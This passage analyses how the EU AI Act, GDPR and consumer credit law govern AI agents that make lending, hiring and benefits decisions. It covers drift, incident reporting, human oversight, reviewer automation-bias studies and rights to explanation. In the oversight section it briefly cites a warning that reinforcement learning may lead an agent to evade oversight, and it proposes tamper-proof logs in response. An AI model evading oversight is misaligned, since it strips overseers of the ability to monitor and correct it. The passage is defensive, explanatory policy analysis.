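Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. The case for this is strong, because if nobody can establish what changed or when, the provider can't know whether it planned the change, whether its test results still apply, or whether it needs a new conformity assessment. Gardhouse and colleagues make the related point that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release.

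One reply is that providers can prevent much of this drift by fixing the model version, clearing the memory after each case and requiring approval for every change to prompts and tools. The agent's output may still vary, but the provider will know which version produced it. The conclusion would then rule out building agents without these controls but leave most lending or hiring agents unaffected.

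The Act allows for systems that keep learning, since Article 15 has a rule on feedback loops and Article 43 provides for planned changes. A provider could let an agent adapt as long as its error rates stay within set limits, but this works only if monitoring detects problems quickly. If a group has 20 applicants a month, a rise in wrongful refusals from 3.4% to 9% means roughly two cases a month instead of one or none. It could take a year or more to distinguish that rise from chance, and the agent would keep wrongly refusing loans in the meantime.

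The argument therefore holds for agents whose drift really is untraceable, and a provider would be wise not to use such an agent for a high-risk purpose. A model that the supplier hosts and can change without notice is harder to deal with. The written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between the provider and the supplier should guarantee fixed versions and advance notice of changes.

### Monitoring and incident reports

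Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems, so the provider of a lending agent should monitor what the agent receives from a separate fraud agent. The European Union dropped a planned binding template for monitoring plans in favour of a voluntary one. This lets providers adapt their monitoring plans to the product, but authorities may find them harder to compare.

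Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the lending agent's 9% error rate were discovered after release and amounted to unlawful discrimination, the provider would have to report it.

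The provider must investigate the incident, but until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider could easily break this rule by accident with an agent, because clearing the memory or switching to a newer model might both stop the harm and destroy the evidence. The provider should first save a copy of the memory, prompts, permissions and traces.

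### What the deployer must do

Deployers must monitor the agent in use and report serious incidents to the provider and the authority. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the agent's purpose. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period, and banks must keep these logs with the records that financial law requires. Six months may be too short, because a rejected applicant might not sue until eight months after the decision. An employer or lender should keep logs long enough to cover likely complaints, within the limits of data protection law.

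Some deployers must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before first use. The duty covers public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, when they use any system listed in Annex III except one for critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer of the credit and insurance systems in points 5(b) and 5(c). A bank with a lending agent and a city with a hiring agent therefore need an assessment, but a supermarket with the same hiring agent does not. A public hospital needs one for an emergency triage agent under Annex III, but not for a diagnostic agent that is high-risk only as a medical device.

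The deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, as well as who may be affected and what harm they could suffer. It also explains how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. The Omnibus lets deployers refer to or reuse the relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, which should save work.

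If the information becomes outdated, the deployer must update it. A bank may not notice that its vendor has replaced the model or added a tool, so its contract should require the vendor to tell it about such changes before they take effect.

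## Human oversight that can change the outcome

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The provider builds oversight measures into the system or specifies measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign suitable people to oversee the system.

The Act requires people to confirm each result only for remote biometric identification, where two people must do so. For other high-risk systems, oversight has to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The AI Act therefore allows a bank's lending agent to refuse loans without prior human approval, as long as people can monitor the agent and change its decisions, although data protection law is stricter.

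### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14(4) lists what the assigned people must be able to do, as far as appropriate and proportionate. For the car-loan agent, they must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies, which includes knowing that it often misreads handwritten payslips and seeing when its refusal rate doubles overnight
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
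- interpret its output correctly, for instance by knowing whether a score of 72 means a 72% chance of repayment or a better score than 72% of applicants
- disregard, override or reverse its output, so that a loan officer can grant a loan the agent refused
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Gardhouse and colleagues object that this list assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and reverse its actions. The objection is strong for an agent that takes hundreds of steps a minute through other companies' systems. It is weaker for a lending agent, because its provider can make the agent hold each refusal letter and payment for a day so that a loan officer has time to step in.

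### Competence, training and authority

Article 26(2) requires the people who oversee the system to have the necessary competence, training and authority, and the deployer's support. A loan officer, for example, needs to understand both lending and the agent. Authority is harder to establish because it depends on how the employer treats people who disagree with the agent. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU institutions' own use of personal data, wants operators to be able to act independently and without fear of repercussions, according to Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025). An officer whose bonus depends on the number of cases closed has little authority if overriding the agent takes 20 minutes and approving its decision takes one click.

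Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act obliges providers to specify oversight measures but doesn't oblige deployers to implement them, which probably overstates the gap. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they follow the instructions for use, and under Article 13 those instructions must describe the oversight measures. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for implementing the measures, which implies that they must implement them. The more serious problem is that a provider can write vague instructions. A deployer can easily follow an instruction such as "A qualified person should review the output", which sets no limit on how many cases that person has to review.

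### The data protection test

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. The Dutch data protection authority's consultation paper *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) treats a decision as "solely" automated if it lacks meaningful human intervention. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the authority's final guidance requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use.

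Article 14 of the AI Act concerns what a system's design allows people to do, while the GDPR test for solely automated decisions concerns what a person did in a particular case. A bank could meet Article 14 with a lending agent that runs automatically while a supervisor monitors it, and the agent's refusals would still be solely automated decisions under the GDPR. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report on human oversight, rejects the assumption that human supervision makes a decision non-automated.

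A deployer can easily fail the GDPR test in hiring. If a recruiter reads only the top 30 of 300 ranked applications, the other 270 applicants have probably received a solely automated rejection, even though a human chooses everyone who is hired.

In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) criticises both laws for neglecting the quality of oversight. Data protection authorities have begun to fill this gap. In a checklist published in May 2026, the EDPS (2026) calls for more formal and robust oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and for clear documentation in every case. The checklist is for EU institutions, but DLA Piper considers it useful for companies preparing for the AI Act.

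### Which form of review suits which decision

Having a person approve each decision in advance suits decisions that are serious, fairly rare and hard to undo, such as dismissing an employee or ending a disabled person's home care. Its weakness is that reviewers see one case at a time. An officer who approves 40 refusals a day cannot notice that the agent wrongly refuses one group 2.6 times as often as everyone else. The officer also cannot help people who never have a case to review, such as a woman who was never shown a job advertisement.

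For frequent decisions that the deployer can correct later, reviewing a random sample makes more sense. The sample shows how often the agent is wrong and whether its mistakes fall on particular groups. But the review helps only the people whose cases are in the sample, unless the deployer uses the findings to look for others with the same problem.

Many deployers will prefer to review only the cases that the agent refers to a person because it is uncertain or a rule requires it. This saves the most time, but it fails when the agent is confidently wrong. Fox Rothschild's *12 myths about automated decision making systems per the EDPS* (2025) says that most systems cannot judge their own limits accurately, so they do not reliably hand over control in unusual situations. A deployer that takes this approach should therefore also check a random sample of the cases the agent did not refer.

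Supervising a running agent means watching its steps and interrupting when something looks wrong. This suits long sequences of small, reversible steps, such as collecting documents from several offices. Gardhouse and colleagues note that oversight becomes difficult when agents work faster than people can follow, or when several agents interact. A supervisor will also miss a mistaken step that looks normal, such as a search with a slightly misspelt name that returns no record. Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful behaviour, may lead an agent to evade oversight. The supervisor's screen should therefore draw on logs the agent cannot edit rather than the agent's own progress reports.

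### Three minutes a case

Suppose a benefits office uses an agent that recommends decisions on 600 claims a day. Five reviewers each spend six hours a day checking them:

5 × 6 × 60 / 600 = 3 minutes per claim

If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, the reviewers receive 30 wrong ones a day. If they catch 30% of those, they correct nine and let 21 through. Over 220 working days, that is 4,620 wrong decisions, each approved by an official.

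Reviewers can also turn right decisions into wrong ones. If they overturn just 2% of the 570 correct recommendations, they add about 11 errors a day while removing nine, so claimants would be slightly better off without the review. A manager who saw about 20 overrides a day in the office's records could easily mistake them for proof that the review works.

The office would need 50 reviewers to spend 30 minutes on every claim. It could instead use its 30 hours of review time more selectively. If 120 of the 600 recommendations are to refuse or cut a benefit, reviewers could spend ten minutes on each of those 120, which takes 20 hours. In the remaining ten hours, they could check 30 randomly chosen approvals for 20 minutes each.

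The other 450 approvals would go out unreviewed, so the office would need a legal basis for making those decisions automatically. Some would overpay claimants, who would be harmed if the office later reclaimed the money. Leaving these approvals unreviewed still seems better than checking every decision for three minutes, because a wrong refusal can leave someone without income immediately. The office would have to test whether ten minutes is enough to catch most wrong refusals.

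### What experiments show about reviewers

In some experiments, reviewers have done worse than the assumed catch rate of 30%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Even among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

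The most relevant evidence for banks and employers comes from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional decided 12 times in a row which of two applicants should get a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a sums task or played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

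In an experiment, one group of professionals made decisions alone, a second received advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those advised by the fair system showed no such preference, and those advised by the generic system discriminated against women. Professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate. Article 14's requirement that reviewers remain aware of automation bias may therefore achieve little if deployers only give reviewers a warning.

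The professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when the advice put one applicant two grades ahead, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences, so frequent overrides do not prove that oversight is good.

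*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found much closer agreement between people and machines. In the study, 528 people in the United States screened CVs online, completing 1,526 usable rounds. In each round, they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four candidates were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose white and other candidates at similar rates. When the simulated AI recommended only one racial group for a high-status job, they favoured that group about 90% of the time. With moderately biased advice, their choices matched the AI's bias almost exactly.

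The experiments' designs probably explain much of the difference. Wilson and colleagues made the four candidates equally qualified, so people in a hurry could use the advice to choose between them, whereas the European professionals could see differences in education, income and interview results. Most of the American participants were not professional recruiters, although hiring experience made no significant difference to their choices. In both experiments, bias in the advice carried over into people's decisions.

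Taking the unconscious bias test before screening seemed to make participants in the American study about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so an employer should not rely on such a test to correct a biased agent.

AI advice can also make people's decisions much better. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct advice greatly increased the chance of an accurate decision, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without help. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had interviewed the patient first. This suggests that the doctors did not simply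 copy the chatbot's assessments, but the comparison did not measure how they respond to a wrong one.

### How people supervise agents in practice

The best usage data on agents come from software development, where a mistake usually does less harm than a wrongly refused benefit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

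In a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, but the decline is what one would expect when people click the same button repeatedly.

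Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Some of those users will have changed their minds rather than found an error, but the rejections suggest that people pay more attention to a few substantial choices than to many small ones. A benefits agent could therefore ask a reviewer to confirm which claim period and household members to assess, rather than to approve each database query.

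Experienced users supervise agents differently from beginners. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but the data do not show how many harmful actions users missed, and a programmer who knows the code can spot a mistake more easily than an official can notice that a medical report is missing.

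### When the agent has chosen the evidence

A reviewer of an ordinary scoring program can usually look at the same file the program used. An agent, however, may have decided which records to request, which pages to read and what to put in its summary. If it misread the income on a payslip, the reviewer can find the mistake only by looking at the payslip.

The screen should therefore show the original document next to each fact that matters to the decision. It should also show what the reviewer would otherwise not know to look for:

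- the sources the agent searched, with the search terms, and any search that failed or returned nothing
- documents in the file that the agent did not open or did not use
- evidence that points the other way, such as a bank statement that contradicts the payslip
- facts that the agent assumed because it could not find them

The reviewer also needs to be able to get more evidence, for instance by calling the applicant or requesting a record. Without this ability, the reviewer can reject the agent's conclusion but cannot replace it with a better one, and the Dutch requirement to consider factors outside the algorithm's input would be almost impossible to meet.

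More explanation does not necessarily help the reviewer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, and the discriminatory advice still influenced decisions. A fluent summary of why the agent refused a claim may also increase trust in a wrong refusal, whether or not it describes the agent's actual reasoning. Linking the summary to its source, such as page 83 of the medical report, lets the reviewer check it.

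Even a well-designed screen cannot show a reviewer a document that never appeared in the agent's searches. For a small random sample of cases, the deployer should have a person collect the evidence from scratch and decide without seeing the agent's work. This is slow, but it is the most direct way to measure what the agent leaves out.

### Does oversight only shift the blame?

One view is that oversight rules mainly give organisations someone to blame. The five officials in the benefits office have three minutes per claim and together approve 21 wrong decisions a day. When one is discovered, the vendor can say the official who approved it should have overridden the agent, and the office can say it had trained the official to do so. The vendor and the office both keep the savings from automation, while the official takes the blame despite having the least influence over the agent's design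 and the caseload.

The Act does not fine individual reviewers. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 belong to the provider and the deployer, and an office that gives its staff three minutes a case has a weak claim to have assigned oversight properly. But the Act doesn't stop an employer from disciplining the reviewer. Interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment also suggest that reviewers rarely resist, because the professionals saw their role as representing their employer, put its interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

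Defenders of oversight reply that it works when the deployer designs it well and measures the results, and there is some evidence for this. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one such design in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training each assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. Half the doctors were also told how accurate ChatGPT is on a benchmark, and saw a traffic light and accuracy rating for each recommendation, based on the average from three other kinds of model. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than that of the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

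The gain is useful, but the interval is wide, so the effect could be large or barely noticeable. The trial also cannot show whether the general figure or the case-by-case warning produced the gain. A warning would have less effect in an office where reviewers have no time to act on it.

The critics are right about oversight that nobody tests. The reply to them succeeds only if the deployer responds to poor results by changing something, such as the caseload, the screen or the agent's role. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recommend replacing reliance on individual reviewers with a system that monitors outcomes, gives guidance on overriding and shows decision-makers data on their performance and biases. Under such a system, a missed error is evidence about the process as well as the reviewer.

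### What a deployer should measure

The override rate is easy to collect, but deployers can easily misread it. If reviewers accept 97% of an agent's recommendations, they may be approving them without review, or the agent may be right 97% of the time. To tell the difference, the deployer needs to know which recommendations were wrong.

An office can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by inserting test cases with known errors into the normal queue, as the study of coding agents did. The cases must be fictitious or closed, so that a missed error harms nobody. About 80 cases are enough to estimate a catch rate near 30% to within ten percentage points. The five reviewers in the benefits office would complete 80 in four weeks if each received four a week.

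| Measure | How to obtain it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong recommendations caught | Test cases with known errors | Reviewers miss most of them |
| Share of correct recommendations overturned | A second person decides a sample of cases without seeing the agent's advice | Reviewers add more errors than they remove |
| Effect of workload | Compare catch rates by time per case and hour of the shift | The rate falls as the day goes on |
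| Effect on different groups | Compare final decisions and overrides for similar cases | Reviewers correct errors for some groups more often than for others |
| Missing evidence | A person collects the evidence for a sample from scratch | The agent often leaves out facts that change the result |
| Successful complaints | Trace each one back to the review | Reviewers approved most of the decisions that were later reversed |

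The deployer should tell reviewers that it uses test cases, and use the results to set workloads and improve training. If it uses the results mainly to punish reviewers, they may start overriding correct recommendations to be safe. The deployer should require a short reason for some approvals as well as for overrides, since otherwise agreeing with the agent is always less work.

An office that finds a catch rate of 30% has to act on the result. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, argued in a policy brief on the draft Act that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm. The final Act does not state this rule, but Article 26(5) contains a similar one. A deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority.

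This duty gives deployers an incentive not to test their reviewers, because a deployer that never tests them is less likely to find such a reason. Market surveillance authorities could correct this by asking every deployer they inspect for its catch rate and treating the lack of one as a sign that the oversight exists only on paper.

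## What people must be told about a decision

Human reviewers miss many of an agent's mistakes, so the person who was refused a loan or a job may be the last one who can spot them. To do so, they must know that an AI system was involved and why it reached its result. The AI Act requires that different information be given to the deployer, to workers and other people affected by a decision, and to anyone who deals with the agent directly. Data protection and consumer credit law add rights that, for loans, are often stronger than the Act's.

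### What the vendor tells the deployer

*Article 13*, as published online by the European Commission, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must also describe the oversight measures and any changes the provider planned in its conformity assessment.

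Some of the most useful items are qualified. The provider has to report how the system performs for particular groups "when appropriate", and describe its ability to help explain an output "where applicable". A provider whose lending agent wrongly refuses one group far more often than everyone else would struggle to argue that reporting the difference is inappropriate. But a provider could use "where applicable" to argue that its agent has no explanatory function to describe.

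Article 13 also ties the required transparency to the duties in one section of the Act's high-risk chapter, but an applicant's right to an explanation is in a different chapter. A bank could therefore owe an applicant an explanation without having the information it needs from its vendor. The general duty to make outputs interpretable should prevent this in most cases, but a bank would be wise to have its contract require the vendor to supply that information. Article 13 gives applicants no right to see the vendor's instructions.

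### Notice to workers and applicants

Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The supermarket that plans to monitor checkout speed would have to tell its 60 employees before the agent starts. The Austrian regulator RTR's *Deployer obligations* includes recruitment systems in this duty, so employers should also tell workers' representatives about an agent that only assesses outside applicants. Article 26(7) does not require consent, though national law may give the representatives more say.

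Under Article 26(11), deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people, or assist in making them, must tell those people that they are subject to the system. This duty applies even if a loan officer makes the final decision, and it covers successful applicants too. Recital 93 says the notice should include the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. The article does not specify when to give the notice, but an applicant who learns of the agent only after a refusal cannot correct a document before the decision.

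People to whom an agent never showed a job advertisement will not receive this notice, because the employer doesn't know who they are.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that people know they are dealing with an AI. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not the system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) say that an agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider cannot predict when its agent will interact with people, the agent should identify itself whenever contact is reasonably likely.

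The second disclosure goes further than the wording of Article 50(1), which covers only the artificial nature of the system, and the guidelines are not binding. It is still sensible, because someone who receives a rejection email from a recruitment agent cannot complain without knowing which employer sent it.

One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually satisfy the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings such as financial advice, insurance and complaints. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a general statement that a website uses AI. An email is exempt if an employee has properly reviewed and sent it, but not just because someone could have reviewed it.

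Article 50 and Article 26(11) can apply separately. An agent that ranks CVs in the background never talks to the applicants, so only Article 26(11) applies. An agent that answers questions about opening hours needs only the Article 50 notice. The lending agent needs both, because an applicant who is told "you are chatting with an AI" has not been told that the AI will also assess the loan. The European Commission allows a single combined notice, but the provider is responsible for the Article 50 part and the bank for the Article 26(11) part, so the bank has to be able to edit the agent's greeting.

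### The right to an explanation in Article 86

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out the Act's own right to an explanation, which a person can exercise against the deployer.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. It therefore does not cover an agent that validly uses the exemption for minor tasks or, on the Commission's reading of the list, a health insurer's claims agent. The largest gap concerns medical devices. If a diagnostic agent is high-risk only through the product route, a patient it wrongly assessed as healthy has no right to an explanation under Article 86. Article 26(11) has the same limit, so the hospital need not tell the patient about the agent either. A triage system with a use listed in Annex III should be covered even if it is also a medical device.

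The deployer must have taken the decision on the basis of the system's output. The wording does not require the decision to be fully automatic, so it covers a refusal that a loan officer approved after reading the agent's recommendation. It is harder to apply when one company produces a score and another acts on it. If a landlord rejects a tenant because of a credit bureau's score, the bureau is the deployer because it runs the system, but the landlord, who may not be a deployer, took the decision. A court could close this gap by treating the score itself as a decision, as EU judges have done in data protection law.

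The decision must also have legal effects or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A deployer can argue that a decision was not significant, for example because it only moved an interview by an hour, but it cannot refuse to explain a significant decision merely because it disagrees that the decision harmed the person's rights.

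If these conditions are met, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For a refused loan, the bank might explain that the agent read the payslip and calculated a score, and that a loan officer followed that score because the applicant's income was too low for the repayments. Article 86 sets no deadline and gives no right to have the decision reviewed.

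*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, asks for guidelines that would make the right more useful. BEUC wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain. These are modest demands, because a bank that can explain a rejection on request can usually do so in the rejection letter. BEUC also wants explanations to help people discover breaches of the Act, such as biased data or poor validation. This is harder to derive from "the main elements of the decision". An applicant who suspects such a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority, which is better placed to examine test records.

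### Whether Article 86 has any effect before December 2027

Article 86 formally already applies. The AI Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* also notes that the Omnibus left unchanged the dates of duties it did not specifically address.

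The right probably has no effect until 2 December 2027. It depends on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6(2), which makes the listed systems high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. To apply the right earlier, a court would have to call a system high-risk before the rule that makes it so applies. An applicant could fairly argue that this doesn't serve the purpose of the delay, since lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were missing and nobody needs a technical standard to explain a refusal, but the court would still face the same obstacle.

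The exemption for older systems in Article 111(2) refers to the Regulation as a whole, so it probably also covers the right to an explanation in Article 86. If a bank keeps using an agent that dates from November 2027 without significantly changing the agent's design, the bank's applicants may never gain this right.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

The GDPR already gives people rights against decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved and the consequences. Where the decision rests on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) lets them ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

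In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered who makes such a decision. A woman could not get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

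This argument would have left her without an explanation from anyone. Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* explains that the bureau would have had no duty to explain a decision it did not make, and the lender generally would not have had the information. The Court therefore ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's finding that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases".

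The ruling sets no percentage, so it is less clear how it applies to a bank that reviews the files of applicants with low scores and lends to a quarter of them. But the ruling should apply to agents from different companies that pass assessments to one another. If a screening company's agent labels a job applicant unsuitable and the employer nearly always follows the label, the screening company may have made the decision.

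Authorities have begun to enforce this. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority barred the credit bureau KSV1870 from scoring a complainant for automated decisions without their consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, separately from the AI Omnibus, which did not amend the GDPR. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the decision. This would make it easier to automate loan decisions, but applicants would keep the right to contest them.

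### What the explanation must contain

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment that she could not afford it. The company behind the assessment told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

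The CJEU held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation". The company had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from this duty. The Court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

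A bank therefore cannot answer an applicant by sending the agent's full trace, even though it may need the trace to prepare the answer. Suppose the agent misread an income of €1,900 as €1,090. In a good explanation, the bank would tell the applicant that the agent used an income of €1,090 and would have approved the loan at an income of €1,600. The applicant could then see the mistake and send the payslip again. The right of access under Article 15 of the GDPR also lets people check whether the personal data behind a decision are correct.

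BEUC argues that this ruling should guide how Article 86 is interpreted, since both rights concern meaningful explanations that help people protect themselves. The comparison works for how clear and accurate an explanation must be, but the GDPR explanation supports a right to contest the decision, and Article 86 includes no such right. Article 86(3) limits the new right to cases that other EU law does not already cover. For this reason, an opinion from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, says the GDPR overshadows Article 86. Article 86 remains useful where a person seriously reviewed the agent's recommendation, because the GDPR right to an explanation of automated decisions may not apply in that case.

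### Trade secrets

According to the CJEU, a company that believes explaining a decision would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court rather than simply refuse to explain. The authority or court then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

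This matters for agents because the bank may not know how its vendor's agent works. The bank still has its duty even if the vendor wants secrecy, so it needs contractual access to any information an authority might demand. The procedure can also be very slow. An Austrian court decided in the phone customer's favour in October 2019, and she was still trying to enforce that decision when the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

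### Stronger rights for consumer loans

The new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, gives borrowers more than either the AI Act or the GDPR does. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including the €12,000 car loan but not an ordinary mortgage.

Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive applies when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer takes part. The consumer can then request human intervention from the lender, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, a chance to respond, and a review of the assessment and the lending decision. A lender that refuses a loan must tell the consumer without delay and, where applicable, disclose the automated processing and the right to a human assessment.

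Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, so it may add little for consumer loans. It will matter more for jobs and public benefits, where no equally broad EU right exists. Like the Platform Work Directive, however, Article 86 depends on national legislation.

### One refused loan

Suppose a bank starts using a vendor's new lending agent in January 2028. The agent relies strongly on a credit bureau's automated score and refuses a car loan without human review. If a loan officer had seriously reviewed the case, the bank's GDPR duties on automated decisions might not apply, but its duties under the Consumer Credit Directive would still apply.

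| Who owes it | To whom | What | When | Rule and starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Bank | Purpose, accuracy, risks, limits and oversight measures | With the agent | AI Act Article 13, December 2027 |
| Vendor, through the agent's design | Applicant | That the agent is an AI; under the guidelines, also that it acts for the bank | By the first interaction | AI Act Article 50(1), August 2026 |
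| Bank | Applicant | That a high-risk system is involved in the decision | No time set; best before the assessment | AI Act Article 26(11), December 2027 |
| Bank | Applicant | That the decision is automated, its logic and its consequences | When the bank collects the data | GDPR Article 13, already applies |
| Bank | Applicant | The refusal, the automated processing and the right to a human assessment | Without delay after the decision | Consumer Credit Directive Article 18, November 2026 |
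| Bank | Applicant | An explanation of the assessment, and a human review | On request | Consumer Credit Directive Article 18, November 2026 |
| Bank | Applicant | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the data used | On request, normally within a month | GDPR Article 15, already applies |
| Credit bureau | Applicant | How it produced the score | On request, normally within a month | GDPR Article 15 and the SCHUFA ruling, already apply |
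| Bank | Applicant | The agent's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, no deadline set | AI Act Article 86, in practice December 2027, and only where other EU law gives no such right |

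## Making an agent's decision explainable

To give the applicant any of these explanations, the bank has to find out why its agent refused the loan. An ordinary scoring program turns one set of inputs into one output, so an explanation only has to connect the two. An agent may take twenty steps before it decides, including choosing which records to fetch, whether to ask for a missing payslip and what to do when a bank statement contradicts a form. If an earlier step recorded the applicant's monthly income as €1,090 instead of €1,900, explaining only the last step could correctly show why the bank refuses people who earn €1,090 but miss the error.

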